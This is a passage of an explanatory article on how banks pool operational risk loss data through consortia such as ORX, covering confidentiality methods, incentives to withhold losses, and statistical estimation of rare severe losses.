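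How much it matters if a reader recognises a bank's record depends on what the record reveals. Someone who recognised Société Générale's would learn little new about the size of the loss, though they might learn the bank's own view of the causes. An ongoing lawsuit is more sensitive, because claimants who identified the bank's record and saw its provision would know roughly how much it expected to pay. The standards therefore let a bank withhold the provision until the case is settled.

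For its largest losses, a bank therefore depends mainly on restrictions on who can see the data to protect its identity. ORX's articles of association cover confidentiality, and any member that might expose a competitor also has its own losses in the pool.

### Would formal privacy methods do better?

Computer scientists have developed several methods that protect identities more precisely than removing names does. Three are relevant here, and all work better for common losses than for extreme ones.

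The first, k-anonymity, requires each record to match at least k − 1 others in every field that someone could use to identify it. With k set to four, a reader who knew everything public about a loss still couldn't narrow it down to fewer than four records. ORX could do this for small frauds with little loss of detail, because rounding the amounts would produce plenty of matches.

For the largest losses, the amount identifies the bank and is also what other banks most need to know. Suppose that the four largest frauds in a pool cost €4.9 billion, €1.2 billion, €0.9 billion and €0.7 billion. ORX could make them match by replacing each amount with the average, €1.925 billion. The total would stay the same, but the largest loss would shrink by 61%, and a bank that fitted a curve to the data would underestimate how bad a fraud can be. The four records would also have to come from four different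 banks, because if they all came from one, a reader could link them to that bank without knowing which record was which.

Differential privacy protects published statistics by adding random noise to them. The amount of noise is chosen so that the result would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. Formally, for a procedure M, any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set of results S,

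P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε means stronger protection. Unlike ORX's rules, the guarantee holds no matter what the reader already knows from newspapers or earlier releases.

The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest change that any one record could make to the answer. One record changes a count of frauds by only one, so with ε = 1 the standard method adds noise that averages about one in either direction, which is negligible in a count of 5,000. But one record could change the total amount lost by billions. If the largest possible loss is €5 billion, the noise also averages €5 billion, more than a third of the €13.8 billion that ORX's banks lost in 2024.

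ORX could reduce the noise by counting every loss above €100 million as exactly €100 million, but that would hide how large the extreme losses were. Protecting a whole bank instead of a single record would require even more noise, because one bank may have thousands of losses in the pool.

Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee, because their values of ε add up. After five years of quarterly releases at ε = 1, the total is 20, and e^20 is about 485 million, so the guarantee offers practically no protection. Differential privacy could suit an annual summary of how often common events occur, but it would be a poor way to share individual severe losses every quarter.

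Secure computation addresses a different problem, the need for somebody to hold the original data. It lets banks calculate a result together without showing their data to one another or to a custodian. Suppose three banks have lost €5 million, €8 million and €20 million and want to know the total. The first bank splits its 5 into three random numbers that add up to 5, such as 12, −9 and 2, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The other two banks do the same with their losses. Each bank then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to €33 million, and no bank has seen another's loss. Real systems use much larger random numbers, so that a single piece reveals nothing about the loss.

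With more elaborate versions of this method, banks could fit a loss curve to their combined data and see only the finished curve. That might be enough for a capital model, but it would be less useful to a manager who wants real cases for a scenario about overcharged mortgages. Quality control would also be harder. Automatic tests could run inside the calculation and alert only the bank concerned, but nobody else could look at a strange record and ask about it. Secure computation also does not disguise the result. If the banks used it to find the largest internal fraud in the pool and the result was €4.9 billion, they would all know whose it was.

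## Why do competing banks share their losses, and what do they hold back?

Banks share their losses mainly because ORX and similar pools give detailed records only to firms that submit their own. Basel II gave them another reason, since a bank that wanted to set capital with its own model needed external data. ORX has kept its members even though the Basel Committee has since abolished those models. The most important records that banks hold back concern lawsuits. ORX's 2011 standards let a member leave out a provision for a lawsuit until the case is over, so some of the largest losses can reach the pool years late.

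### What a bank gains by withholding

Suppose ten banks are considering a pool. Each bank's records are worth €100,000 a year to each of the other nine, and contributing costs a bank €300,000 a year in staff time and legal risk. If all ten contribute, each receives information worth €900,000 and ends up €600,000 better off. But if anyone can read the pool, a bank that contributes nothing still receives the same information and saves the €300,000. Every bank has this incentive to free ride, whatever the others do, so the pool would end up empty even though all ten would be better off if they all contributed.

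ORX's founders dealt with it by letting banks see other banks' losses only in the business categories for which they had submitted their own. In the example, this makes withholding worse than contributing:

| What happens | Bank's yearly gain if anyone can read the pool | Bank's yearly gain if only contributors can |
|---|---|---|
| All ten banks contribute | €600,000 | €600,000 |
| The bank withholds and the other nine contribute | €900,000 | €0 |
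| Nobody contributes | €0 | €0 |

Even with this rule, no bank wants to go first. A bank gains from contributing only if at least four other banks do too, because three other banks' records are worth exactly what it costs to join. A pool is therefore easier to start when a group of banks joins together. The British Bankers' Association launched its database, GOLD, with 22 banks, according to *BBA Launches Loss Database, 22 Banks Sign Up*.

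The rule also doesn't stop a bank from submitting most of its losses and hiding the worst one. Suppose €250,000 of the bank's €300,000 cost comes from the risk that a single huge loss will leak. If the bank leaves out that loss, it keeps its access and gains €850,000 instead of €600,000.

Kiss and Homolya (2013), in *On the optimal design of operational risk data consortia*, used game theory to study when banks would report such losses honestly. Homolya had earlier managed the Hungarian pool, HunOR. In their model, if banks report only once and nobody can detect a false report, a bank with a large loss always does better by hiding it. If they report repeatedly, honesty can last, because a bank that cheats may destroy a pool it will need later. Suppose each bank reports honestly until it notices that someone has cheated, and then stops for good. If costs and benefits stay the same over time,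 honesty pays when

p × c ≤ δ^(D+1).

Here p is the chance that a bank has a large loss in any period, and c is the cost of reporting one, as a share of what the pool is worth to the bank per period. D is the number of periods before the other banks notice that it is withholding losses, and δ is how much the bank values a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now. With p = 0.1, c = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the bank does better by reporting honestly as long as the others would notice within 27 periods.

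This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the model assumes that one dishonest bank makes the pool useless to everyone else. In a pool of 80 banks, one missing loss might barely change the data, and the other banks might never notice. If they did, they would probably stay in the pool. Distrust can also be self-fulfilling in the model, because a bank that expects the others to cheat does best by cheating too. Kiss and Homolya knew of no published evidence that banks misreport to pools, but such evidence would be hard to find when the records are anonymous.

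### Capital rules and the value of the data

In 2002, banks expected the advanced measurement approach to save them a lot of capital. *New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture* reported that it could cut a bank's operational risk charge by 25% compared with the standardised approach, one of the simpler methods based on gross income. With that reduction, a bank facing a €1 billion charge would have needed €250 million less capital. If capital cost the bank five percentage points a year more than borrowing, it would have saved €12.5 million a year. By comparison, ORX membership in 2026 costs £47,250 a year after a joining fee of £59,500, according to ORX's *From insight to impact* (2026).

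Steinhoff and Merchant's *Exchanging times* called external data "absolutely necessary" for banks that wanted to use the approach. But a bank could have met this requirement by buying a database of losses reported in the news, without revealing anything about itself. Banks that chose a pool presumably wanted data on the many losses that never become public.

It is hard to tell from the early history whether banks shared losses to improve risk management or to meet capital rules. GOLD began in 2000, four years before the Basel Committee issued Basel II. UK Finance's *Global Operations and Loss Database (GOLD)* gives its original purpose as improving risk management, but the Committee was already rethinking its capital rules by then, and banks may have been preparing for them. ORX grew from 36 members after its first five years to 52 by April 2009 (Treasury & Risk, 2009), while banks were adopting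 Basel II.

Banks appear to have reasons to pool losses besides lowering their capital requirements. If that were the only reason, they should have left the exchange after the Basel Committee changed its rules, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes. The version effective from January 2023 no longer lets banks use their own models for operational risk capital. More than 80 banks still take part, according to ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service*, compared with the 74 whose losses from 2002 to 2017 researchers studied.

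Members say they use the data to compare themselves with their peers. One member quoted in ORX's *Operational risk loss data exchange* uses the comparison to decide where to focus its efforts to reduce losses. A smaller bank told ORX that its senior managers now discuss what worries other institutions. ORX chose these comments to advertise its services, so they show why satisfied members stay but not how many members agree.

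Regulators still give banks some reason to take part. British banks use GOLD in their internal capital assessments, in which each bank works out how much capital its own risks require. ORX also advertises that supervisors have praised members for using its frameworks. A bank might pay for the data partly to impress its supervisor, even though the data no longer reduce its required capital through an approved model.

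ORX still reserves its most detailed data for contributors. A firm can subscribe to ORX Lite for £10,250 a year without submitting any losses. Subscribers receive the annual loss reports and other research, but no access to the loss exchange.

### Lawsuits, leaks and staff time

Banks are most reluctant to share information about pending lawsuits. In many countries, a court can order one side to give the other its relevant documents, a process called discovery. If claimants obtained a record showing that a bank had set aside €200 million for their case, they would have little reason to settle for €50 million.

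American banks have objected to giving this information even to their regulator. In 2012 the Federal Reserve proposed that large banks report details of their litigation reserves, the money they set aside for individual cases. The Clearing House, an association of large banks, argued in *TCH Raises Safety and Soundness Concerns on Bank Disclosures of Legal Reserves* (2012) that disclosure could seriously harm a bank as a defendant, whether or not the claim had merit. The association objected again when the Federal Reserve proposed further reporting on reserves (The Clearing House, 2014).

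Laycock explains that a member bank could withhold a provision from ORX until settlement, unless it had already disclosed the amount publicly. The bank still had to report outside lawyers' fees as they arose.

Suppose customers sue a bank in January 2012. The bank spends €8 million on lawyers over five years, makes a confidential provision of €200 million in 2013, and settles for €250 million in 2017. Until the settlement, other members see only the legal fees, which never reach the €10 million at which ORX requires information on causes. In 2017 the loss rises to €258 million, but its date of recognition remains 2012, when the bank first paid its lawyers. Anyone who used the pool in 2015 to estimate the cost of such lawsuits would have missed almost all of this loss.

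A bank can also leave a case out of the database until it ends. In one of Laycock's examples, a bank dismisses a trader for alleged rogue trading that cost €10 million, and the trader denies wrongdoing. If the bank cannot be sure the loss was operational, it reports nothing, not even legal fees, until the dispute is over.

These delays matter because many legal disputes fall under "clients, products and business practices", by far the most expensive event type in the 2004 American collection. Most delayed losses should eventually appear, since members resubmit their whole history every quarter. But if a bank leaves ORX before a case is settled, the pool may never receive the final amount.

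Some gaps in the data have nothing to do with lawsuits. New members could leave out businesses or countries where their records were poor, although ORX expected them to have plans to fill the gaps. Members also did not have to report losses at subsidiaries they only partly owned.

Banks also worry about their reputations. Kiss and Homolya cite research by Perry and de Fontnouvelle, who found that when a bank announced a loss caused by an outside event, its market value fell by about the amount of the loss, and by more when the cause was internal fraud. Most very large losses eventually reach the press, so a bank that hides one from the pool may only delay the news, though the delay can help it prepare its explanation.

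Firms in other industries have stopped sharing information because of leaks. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reports that in 2003 the security firm Next Generation Software Services broke off relations with CERT, an American centre that collects reports of software flaws. The firm claimed that CERT had passed its information to third parties, including potential competitors.

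Competition law is probably a smaller obstacle. It restricts sharing information that could help rivals coordinate their prices, such as planned fees. Old, anonymous records of fraud and clerical errors would help little with that. The income figures that members submit with their losses would be more sensitive if competitors could see each bank's figures.

Collecting the data also takes staff time. According to the Federal Reserve, when it proposed that banks file their quarterly stress-test data within 40 days of the end of most quarters, trade associations asked for 60, saying the same staff were busy with other reports. ORX members had about eight weeks after the quarter ended. They could choose a timetable that suited them, although they had far less to submit.

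### Does sharing make firms more careful?

Pooling could make banks less careful if they rely on one another's work instead of doing their own. Economists have studied this possibility in computer security, where firms share information about attacks and defences.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each choose how much to spend on protection. Each firm minimises its spending plus its expected loss from a breach:

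x + P(x, y) × L.

Here x is the firm's own spending, y is the part of the other firm's spending that the firm benefits from through sharing, L is the cost of a breach, and P is the probability of one. In the simplest version, each euro of y protects the firm as much as a euro of x. Suppose each firm would spend €9 million alone, and each shares half of its work. Each then spends €6 million, gets the equivalent of another €3 million from the other, and is as safe as before.

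With other assumptions, sharing can make security better or worse. If P = 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)) and L = 100, a firm on its own spends 9 and has a 10% chance of a breach. If its partner's shared work is worth 3, the firm cuts its spending to 4, yet its chance of a breach falls to 5%. In another of the paper's examples, sharing leads a firm to cut its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more on security than it loses from the extra risk.

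The model also predicts that firms free to choose how much to share will share nothing. The more one firm shares, the less its partner spends, so the firm gets less useful information in return. Gordon and colleagues suggest making each firm pay for the other's actual losses, minus a fixed subsidy, so that each has a reason to help prevent them.

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more optimistic conclusion by including customers. In their model, sharing makes customers more confident in both firms' security, which increases demand and makes further investment in security more profitable. When one firm shares more, the other therefore shares and invests more too. The effect is stronger when the firms' products are similar, because firms that would otherwise compete fiercely on price gain more from the extra demand. But firms still hold some information back because it might leak, and they would not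 share at all if sharing did not increase customers' confidence.

The customer effect is probably weak for loss pools, since few people choose a bank because it belongs to ORX. The cost-saving effect may be weak too. Firms in Gordon and colleagues' model share work that directly protects their partners, whereas an ORX record gives the size and type of a loss without explaining how to prevent it. A bank could even spend more if the record shows that a risk is worse than it thought. With the formula P = 1/(x + 1), for example, a firm that raises its estimate of L from 100 to 400 should increase its spending from 9 to 19. Neither paper tests its predictions on banks' loss pools, so it is uncertain whether pooling makes banks more or less careful overall.

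### Voluntary or compulsory?

A supervisor can require reports from banks that would never join a pool, and a bank cannot stop reporting when its record becomes embarrassing. In the United States, this power comes from section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis. The Federal Reserve (2012) listed 19 firms that filed the operational risk part of its stress-test reports. According to the Federal Reserve, the requirement now covers holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets, so smaller banks' losses are still missing. Within that group, though, compulsory reporting should be more complete than voluntary reporting, especially since supervisors can inspect a bank's accounts.

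Banks may be more candid with a pool than with a regulator, because a pool cannot fine them or raise their capital requirements. By contrast, under the later Basel formula, the losses a bank records can increase its capital requirement. Requiring banks to report does not remove their fear of leaks. Kiss and Homolya cite a report by John Rumsey that such fears may lead banks to conceal information in Argentina, where they have to take part in a loss database. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a law requiring reports is not enough unless someone can check them.

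The clearest advantage of a voluntary pool is access to data on individual losses. ORX's members can analyse these data, while banks that file with the Federal Reserve receive no records in return. Under the Basel disclosure template published by BIS, a bank publicly reports the number and total amount of its losses of €20,000 or more for each of the past ten years. But these totals do not show how large the individual losses were, so they are of little help in estimating rare ones.

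The Italian pool, DIPO, combines elements of both systems. Its custodian knows which bank sent each record and compares the records with other databases. Banca d'Italia, the central bank, sometimes requests data from the pool. According to Kiss and Homolya, this puts strong pressure on members to report honestly. But members have to trust the custodian and the central bank with their identities.

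Kiss and Homolya argue that infrequent checks can keep a pool's members honest if cheats are excluded for long enough, but their formula suggests that the checks would have to be quite frequent. In their numerical example, a bank has a 10% chance of a large loss in each period and values a benefit next period at 90% of the same benefit now. If the pool checks each bank in half of all periods, the threat of permanent exclusion is enough to deter cheating. If it checks in only 10% of periods, the threat deters a bank only when the cost of reporting a large loss is below 0.03% of what the pool is worth to it per period. A check catches a bank only if the bank has a large loss to hide at the time, so catching a cheat at that rate would take 100 periods on average.

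In the model, a large enough fine deters misreporting even when checks are rare. But if checks happen in 10% of periods and the reporting cost is half the pool's value per period, the fine would have to be about 19,000 times that value. Kiss and Homolya knew of no pool that fines its members. GOLD's agreement asked banks to report to the best of their ability and set no penalty for failing to. Anecdotal evidence suggests that some pools suspend members for misreporting and readmit them once they supply the missing data.

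## How are rare, severe losses estimated from pooled records?

Banks usually estimate how many losses to expect in a year and how large each one might be, then combine the two to estimate how high total losses could be in a bad year. This method, the loss distribution approach, came from insurance and became the most popular way to meet the requirements of the advanced measurement approach. Pooled records mainly help banks estimate the sizes of losses, since a bank can count its own losses fairly well.

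Suppose a bank suffers an average of 10 losses a year above €1 million. Under plausible assumptions about their sizes, its 99.9th percentile annual loss is about €1.6 billion. But the bank could tell from ten years of its own records only that the figure was probably between €0.4 billion and €6.8 billion. If 80 identical banks pooled their records, they could narrow the range to between €1.35 billion and €1.86 billion.

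### The number of losses and their sizes

The bank's total loss in a year, Z, is the sum of its individual losses:

Z = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N.

N is the number of losses in the year, and X₁, X₂ and so on are their sizes. If the bank has three losses, of €1 million, €2 million and €40 million, then N is 3 and Z is €43 million.

Banks usually assume that N follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. The probability of exactly k losses in a year is

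P(N = k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the average number of losses a year, e is about 2.718, and k! is 1 × 2 × … × k. A bank can estimate λ by dividing its number of recorded losses by the number of years. With λ = 10, the chance of exactly ten losses is 12.5%, and a year with 20 or more comes about once in 290 years.

The sizes vary far more than the count. There might be twice as many losses as usual in a bad year, but a single loss can be a thousand times the usual size. The severity distribution describes the sizes. Its distribution function F(x) is the probability that a loss is no larger than x, and its density f(x) shows how likely losses are to fall close to x. The standard version of the approach assumes that all the losses come from the same severity distribution, and that their sizes don't depend on one another or on how many there are.

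That would be a poor assumption for a bank's cheque frauds and lawsuits taken together, so banks divide their losses into groups and model each one separately. Combining the Basel II business lines and event types gives up to 56 groups. Adding up the groups' 99.9th percentiles gives a cautious total because it assumes every group has its worst year at the same time. In *Loss Distribution Approach for operational risk*, Frachot, Georges and Roncalli (2001) instead treated the groups as independent, using data from the French bank Crédit Lyonnais, and the total fell by about a third. The bank in the example has only one group.

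### The missing small losses

Commercial databases of public losses often start at $1 million, far above ORX's threshold of €20,000. A bank that ignores a database's threshold when it fits a severity curve usually underestimates severe losses, even though the records contain only the larger losses.

Suppose a group of banks has 200 losses a year whose sizes follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Half of the losses are below €20,000, the median. The standard deviation of the logarithms, σ, is 2, so about one loss in six is more than seven times the median. The pool receives only the 100 losses a year above €20,000.

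Suppose an analyst fits a lognormal curve to these 100 losses as if nothing were missing. The estimate of the typical loss is too high, at about €99,000, because the small losses are missing. The estimate of σ is too low, at only 1.2, because the remaining losses are more alike in size. The error in σ affects estimates of severe losses much more than the error in the typical loss does. On the true curve, the banks should expect one loss above €137 million in a thousand years, but the analyst's curve puts that threshold at €17 million.

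These figures use formulas from *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk* (Luo, Shevchenko and Donnelly, 2007), which tested the mistake over a wide range of conditions. The mistake lowered the estimated 99.9th percentile annual loss by up to about 35% when σ = 1, and could lower it by more than 50% when σ = 2.

To correct the mistake, the analyst replaces f(x) with the density of a loss that has already passed the threshold u:

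f(x) / (1 − F(u)).

The denominator is the share of all losses that exceed u. In the example it is one half, so the density doubles for every size above €20,000 and is zero below it. The analyst then looks for the curve that makes the recorded losses x₁, x₂, …, x_n most probable, by maximising the likelihood

[f(x₁) / (1 − F(u))] × [f(x₂) / (1 − F(u))] × … × [f(x_n) / (1 − F(u))].

The number of losses needs the same correction. Dividing the 100 recorded losses a year by one half gives the true figure of 200.

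The correction can make a large difference with real data. *Estimation of Operational Value-at-Risk in the Presence of Minimum Collection Threshold* (Chernobai, Menn and colleagues, 2010) applied it to 233 publicly reported losses of at least $1 million from external causes such as disasters and fraud. The correction raised the 99th percentile annual loss from $1.7 billion to $4.3 billion with a lognormal curve, and from $8.4 billion to $26.5 billion with a heavier-tailed curve, the generalised Pareto. The choice of curve mattered more than the correction. The losses came from firms around the world, so neither result applies to any one bank.

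Some modellers take a shortcut and shift an ordinary curve so that it starts at the threshold. This underestimates the number of losses and overestimates their size. Luo and colleagues found that the resulting 99.9th percentile was usually too high. It was up to double the correct figure with σ = 1, but mostly less than 10% too high with σ = 2. A regulator might accept an overestimate. But the shortcut also understates the uncertainty in the fitted curve, and when Luo and colleagues accounted for that uncertainty in a worked example, the shortcut gave too low a figure.

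The proper correction infers unrecorded losses from recorded ones, so it works only if small and large losses follow the same curve. Shevchenko (2009), in *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*, therefore advises extreme caution when a large share of the losses is missing. Sometimes the method gives no answer. Ergashev, Pavlikov and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Truncated Data Samples in Operational Risk Modeling*, discuss cases where the likelihood keeps rising as the curve becomes more extreme, so there is no best fit.

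Banks could make the correction more reliable by counting their small losses, even without recording the amounts. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (Hadley, Joe and Nolde, 2018) recommends this because each fitted curve implies that some share of losses fell below the threshold, and a count would let banks check that share. When there is no count, the paper rules out curves that put more than half of all losses below the threshold. It also notes that a bank combining its own data with a pool's may have to apply the higher of the two thresholds. For example, a bank that records losses from €10,000 might have to drop those below €20,000 before adding ORX's data.

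### A curve for the largest losses

A bank that cares only about severe losses can avoid much of this trouble by fitting a curve to the large losses alone. A result in statistics, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, helps it choose the curve. For most severity distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > x, given that X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ).

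The left side is the chance that a loss exceeds x if it exceeds u, which is now €1 million instead of the reporting threshold. The scale β stretches or shrinks the amounts above u. The shape ξ determines how slowly losses become rarer as they get larger, and a higher ξ means a heavier tail. The formula covers only losses above u, so the missing small losses don't affect it as long as u is at least as high as the reporting threshold and λ counts only losses above u.

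The example bank has β = €0.8 million and ξ = 0.8, so the formula reduces to x^(−1.25), where x is the loss in millions of euros. A loss ten times as large is therefore about 18 times as rare. The bank should expect a loss above €10 million roughly every two years, one above €100 million every 32 years, and one above €1 billion every 560 years. If ξ were zero and the scale the same, a loss above €10 million would occur about once in 7,700 years.

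The next table keeps the scale at €0.8 million and the number of losses at 10 a year, and changes only the shape.

| Shape ξ | Average size of a loss above €1 million | Size that a loss exceeds once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €2.6 million | €0.16 billion |
| 0.8 | €5 million | €1.6 billion |
| 1.0 | Infinite | €8 billion |
| 1.2 | Infinite | €42 billion |

The average loss is infinite when ξ is 1 or more, because losses then grow in size at least as fast as they become rarer. When ξ is 1, for example, losses ten times as large are about a tenth as common. Losses between €100 million and €1 billion therefore add about as much to the average as losses between €10 million and €100 million, and so does every higher tenfold range, without limit. The average of the recorded losses never settles, because a large enough new loss eventually raises it again.

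A curve with ξ of 1 or more implies an infinite average loss, which is impossible for a bank, so the curve must be wrong for sufficiently large losses. Its 99.9th percentile is still finite, but may be more than the bank is worth. Estimates of ξ above 1 do occur in practice. Marco Moscadelli estimated ξ at between about 0.6 and 1.5 from the Basel Committee's data on losses in 2001, according to Böcker and Klüppelberg's *Operational VaR*.

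Pooling itself may produce some of these high values. Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2010), in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*, report evidence that individual banks' losses have a finite average, while pooled losses may not. This may be because the riskiest banks or businesses account for most of the largest losses in a mixed pool, even if they contribute few of its records.

Modellers also have to choose the threshold u. The theorem's approximation is poor if u is too low, but few losses remain above u if it is too high. Shevchenko notes that for one family of curves that modellers have used for operational losses, the approximation improves extremely slowly as the threshold rises, so even a high threshold can give inaccurate results. Below u, a bank can use the loss sizes in its records, because small losses are plentiful and have little effect on the 99.9th percentile.

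Ordinary tests of fit do little to help choose a curve, because a curve can match thousands of common losses well and still be far off for the largest. Frachot and colleagues suggest checking what each curve implies about the largest loss. They fitted two curves to Crédit Lyonnais's losses from theft and fraud. The first implied that a new set of records of the same size would almost certainly contain a loss larger than any so far, while the second, a lognormal curve, gave a 25% chance. If conditions stay the same, either set is equally likely to contain the larger maximum, so a figure near 50% would be unsurprising. Frachot and colleagues concluded that the first curve greatly overstated the extreme risks.

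### Simulating the yearly total

Even when a bank knows λ, β and ξ, there is usually no exact formula for the distribution of its yearly total. The simplest solution is to simulate a very large number of years on a computer:

1. Draw the number of losses, N, from the Poisson distribution.
2. Draw N loss sizes from the severity distribution.
3. Add them up and store the total.

To draw a size, the computer picks a random number p between 0 and 1 and finds the loss that a share p of losses exceed. For the generalised Pareto curve, this is

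x = u + (β/ξ) × (p^(−ξ) − 1).

In the example, p = 0.5 gives a loss of €1.7 million, p = 0.01 gives €40 million, and p = 0.0001 gives €1.6 billion. Most simulated years contain about ten losses of a few million euros each, but a very few contain a catastrophic loss.

After simulating 100,000 years, the computer sorts the yearly totals. The 99.9th percentile is the total that only the worst 100 years exceed. Shevchenko treats 100,000 years as a typical minimum. His error formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about the 80th to the 120th largest total, or roughly €1.4 billion to €1.9 billion in the example. A bank could reduce this error to about 2% either way by simulating ten million years.

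Faster methods exist, but they don't improve the estimates of λ, β or ξ. More computing gives a more exact answer for the curve the bank has fitted, even if that curve is wrong.

### One huge loss

There is also a shortcut that needs no simulation. When losses have a heavy tail, a disastrous year is nearly always the result of one huge loss, not an unlucky run of moderate ones. Böcker and Klüppelberg used this fact to derive the single-loss approximation. For a large amount x, the chance that the year's total exceeds x is roughly the number of losses times the chance that any one of them exceeds x:

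P(Z > x) ≈ λ × P(X > x).

For the 99.9th percentile annual loss, the left side is 0.001. The chance that a single loss exceeds x must then be 0.001/λ, so

99.9th percentile annual loss ≈ F⁻¹(1 − 0.001/λ).

F⁻¹(q) is the size that a share q of losses do not exceed. The example bank has 10 losses a year above €1 million, or 10,000 in a thousand years, so it needs the size that only one such loss in 10,000 exceeds. With p = 0.0001 in the formula for drawing losses, the answer in millions of euros is

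1 + (0.8/0.8) × (0.0001^(−0.8) − 1) = 1,585.

This is the €1.6 billion given at the start.

The approximation leaves out the rest of the year's losses. These average about €50 million in the example, so a better estimate is about €1.63 billion. In *Operational VAR meaningful means*, Böcker and Sprittulla (2006) derived a correction that greatly reduces the error when the average loss is finite.

The single-loss approximation is less reliable when the tail is lighter, because moderate losses then contribute more to a bad year. In *Can the single-loss approximation method compete with the standard monte carlo simulation*, Hess found it more accurate than a simulation with a million losses when severity followed a heavy-tailed lognormal curve. With a lighter-tailed curve, its estimate was much too low. In *The Calculation of Minimum Regulatory Capital*, Degen warns against using the approximation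 without checking its accuracy.

The formula also shows that the 99.9th percentile depends on the average number of losses but hardly at all on how much that number varies from year to year. The result is much more sensitive to ξ than to λ. Raising the example bank's estimate of λ by 10%, from 10 to 11, would increase the result by 8%, while raising ξ by 10%, from 0.8 to 0.88, would increase it by 90%, to €3 billion.

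The estimate grows faster with the time horizon than it would for lighter-tailed risks, and Böcker and Klüppelberg conclude that operational risk "can be a long-term killer". Under the square-root rule commonly used for market risk, the ten-year figure would be about three times the one-year figure. The example bank's ten-year figure is €10 billion, more than six times its one-year figure.

### What eighty banks gain by pooling

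So far the example bank has known its true ξ. In reality it has to estimate ξ from its records, and ten years give it about 100 losses above €1 million. For the generalised Pareto distribution, the standard error of the estimate, a measure of how far it is likely to be off, is approximately

(1 + ξ) / √n

where n is the number of losses. With ξ = 0.8 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.18. If the bank's estimate is one standard error too low, it will use ξ = 0.62 and calculate a 99.9th percentile annual loss of €0.39 billion. If the estimate is one standard error too high, it will use ξ = 0.98 and get €6.8 billion.

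Pooling increases n. Eighty identical banks together have 8,000 such losses in ten years, which one bank would need 800 years to collect. The table holds the scale fixed at €0.8 million.

| Banks | Losses in ten years | Standard error of ξ | 99.9th percentile annual loss, one standard error either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.18 | €0.39 billion to €6.8 billion |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.057 | €1.0 billion to €2.5 billion |
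| 80 | 8,000 | 0.020 | €1.35 billion to €1.86 billion |

An estimate falls within one standard error of the truth about two-thirds of the time. For 95% confidence, the bank must allow about two standard errors, which gives a range of €0.1 billion to €30 billion from its own data. That range is too wide to use for setting capital. The pooled data give a 95% range of about €1.15 billion to €2.2 billion.

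The first few banks to join a pool improve the estimate most. Going from one bank to ten cuts the standard error by 0.12, while the next 70 cut it by less than 0.04. A fairly small pool can therefore be useful, at least if its members are very similar.

Pooling also reduces how far the bank has to extend its curve beyond the recorded losses. The largest of one bank's 100 losses would typically be about €54 million, so an estimate of €1.6 billion is about 30 times that amount. The pool has a slightly better than even chance of containing a loss above €1.6 billion. One or two such losses would be too few to estimate their frequency directly, but they would help show whether the curve was plausible.

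The table uses a fixed scale to keep the calculation simple. A real bank would estimate the scale as well as the shape, which would make the ranges slightly narrower because errors in the two tend to offset each other.

A bank with little data should also hold more capital to allow for uncertainty in its estimates. Luo and colleagues account for this uncertainty by drawing new parameter values for each simulated year, giving more weight to values that fit the data well. Suppose the example bank estimates ξ at 0.8 from its own 100 losses and assumes the error follows a bell curve. Years with a high ξ add far more catastrophes than years with a low ξ remove, so the 99.9th percentile rises from €1.6 billion to about €3.7 billion. With the pool's 8,000 losses, the percentile would rise by only about 1%. A bank that makes this allowance could therefore more than halve its estimate by joining the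 pool, even though its risk has not changed.

Shevchenko describes a common practice in which a bank fits the severity curve to its own and external losses together but estimates the frequency from its own records alone. The frequency then reflects the bank's own size and controls. Using only its own records for frequency loses little precision in the example. Ten years of data give λ a standard error of 1, and a shift of that size changes the result by about 8% either way.

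### What the gain depends on

The calculation assumes that the 80 banks are alike. Suppose half of them have ξ = 0.6 and half have ξ = 1. The 99.9th percentile annual loss would then be €0.33 billion for a bank in the safer half and €8 billion for one in the riskier half. A single curve fitted to all the losses could have a tiny standard error and still be badly wrong for every bank. Makarov and Mirzai, in *Severity modelling with external loss data*, also warn that a severity curve fitted to pooled data does not always suit an individual bank.

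One way to reduce the problem is to pool only similar losses. In *Modeling Operational Loss Severity Distributions from Consortium Data*, Cope repeatedly grouped types of loss in the ORX database that had similar severity distributions, so that a few curves could describe the whole database. The procedure could also multiply losses by a constant to align two distributions, a simple form of the scaling that banks use to adjust for differences between firms.

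The losses also have to be independent. Banks often sell the same products and use the same suppliers, so one court ruling or software fault can cause losses at many of them. Suppose every event in the pool hits four banks and costs each the same amount. The 8,000 records then describe only 2,000 separate events. The standard error doubles to 0.04, and the range widens to €1.15 billion to €2.2 billion. An analyst who treated the records as independent would still report the narrower range.

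Unusual losses cause a related difficulty. Horbenko and colleagues point out that five freak losses among 5,000 are enough to make a direct estimate of the 99.9th percentile meaningless, and that the usual curve fitting does not solve this. They propose robust methods, which limit how much any one loss can change the result. This makes the estimate more stable, but it is risky if the supposed freak is an early sign of losses to come. They acknowledge that nobody can reliably tell a freak loss from an early sign.

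Finally, the estimate assumes that future losses will resemble past ones. Adding banks does not help, because all 80 sets of records cover the same ten years. If a new law doubled the number of large losses without changing their sizes, the 99.9th percentile annual loss would rise to about €2.8 billion, well above the top of the pool's range. The standard error would not reflect this change, because it measures only how precisely the pool describes the years it covers. In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues judged many of the problems with estimating a 99.9th percentile from the available data to be insurmountable.

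## How is one bank's loss made to fit another?

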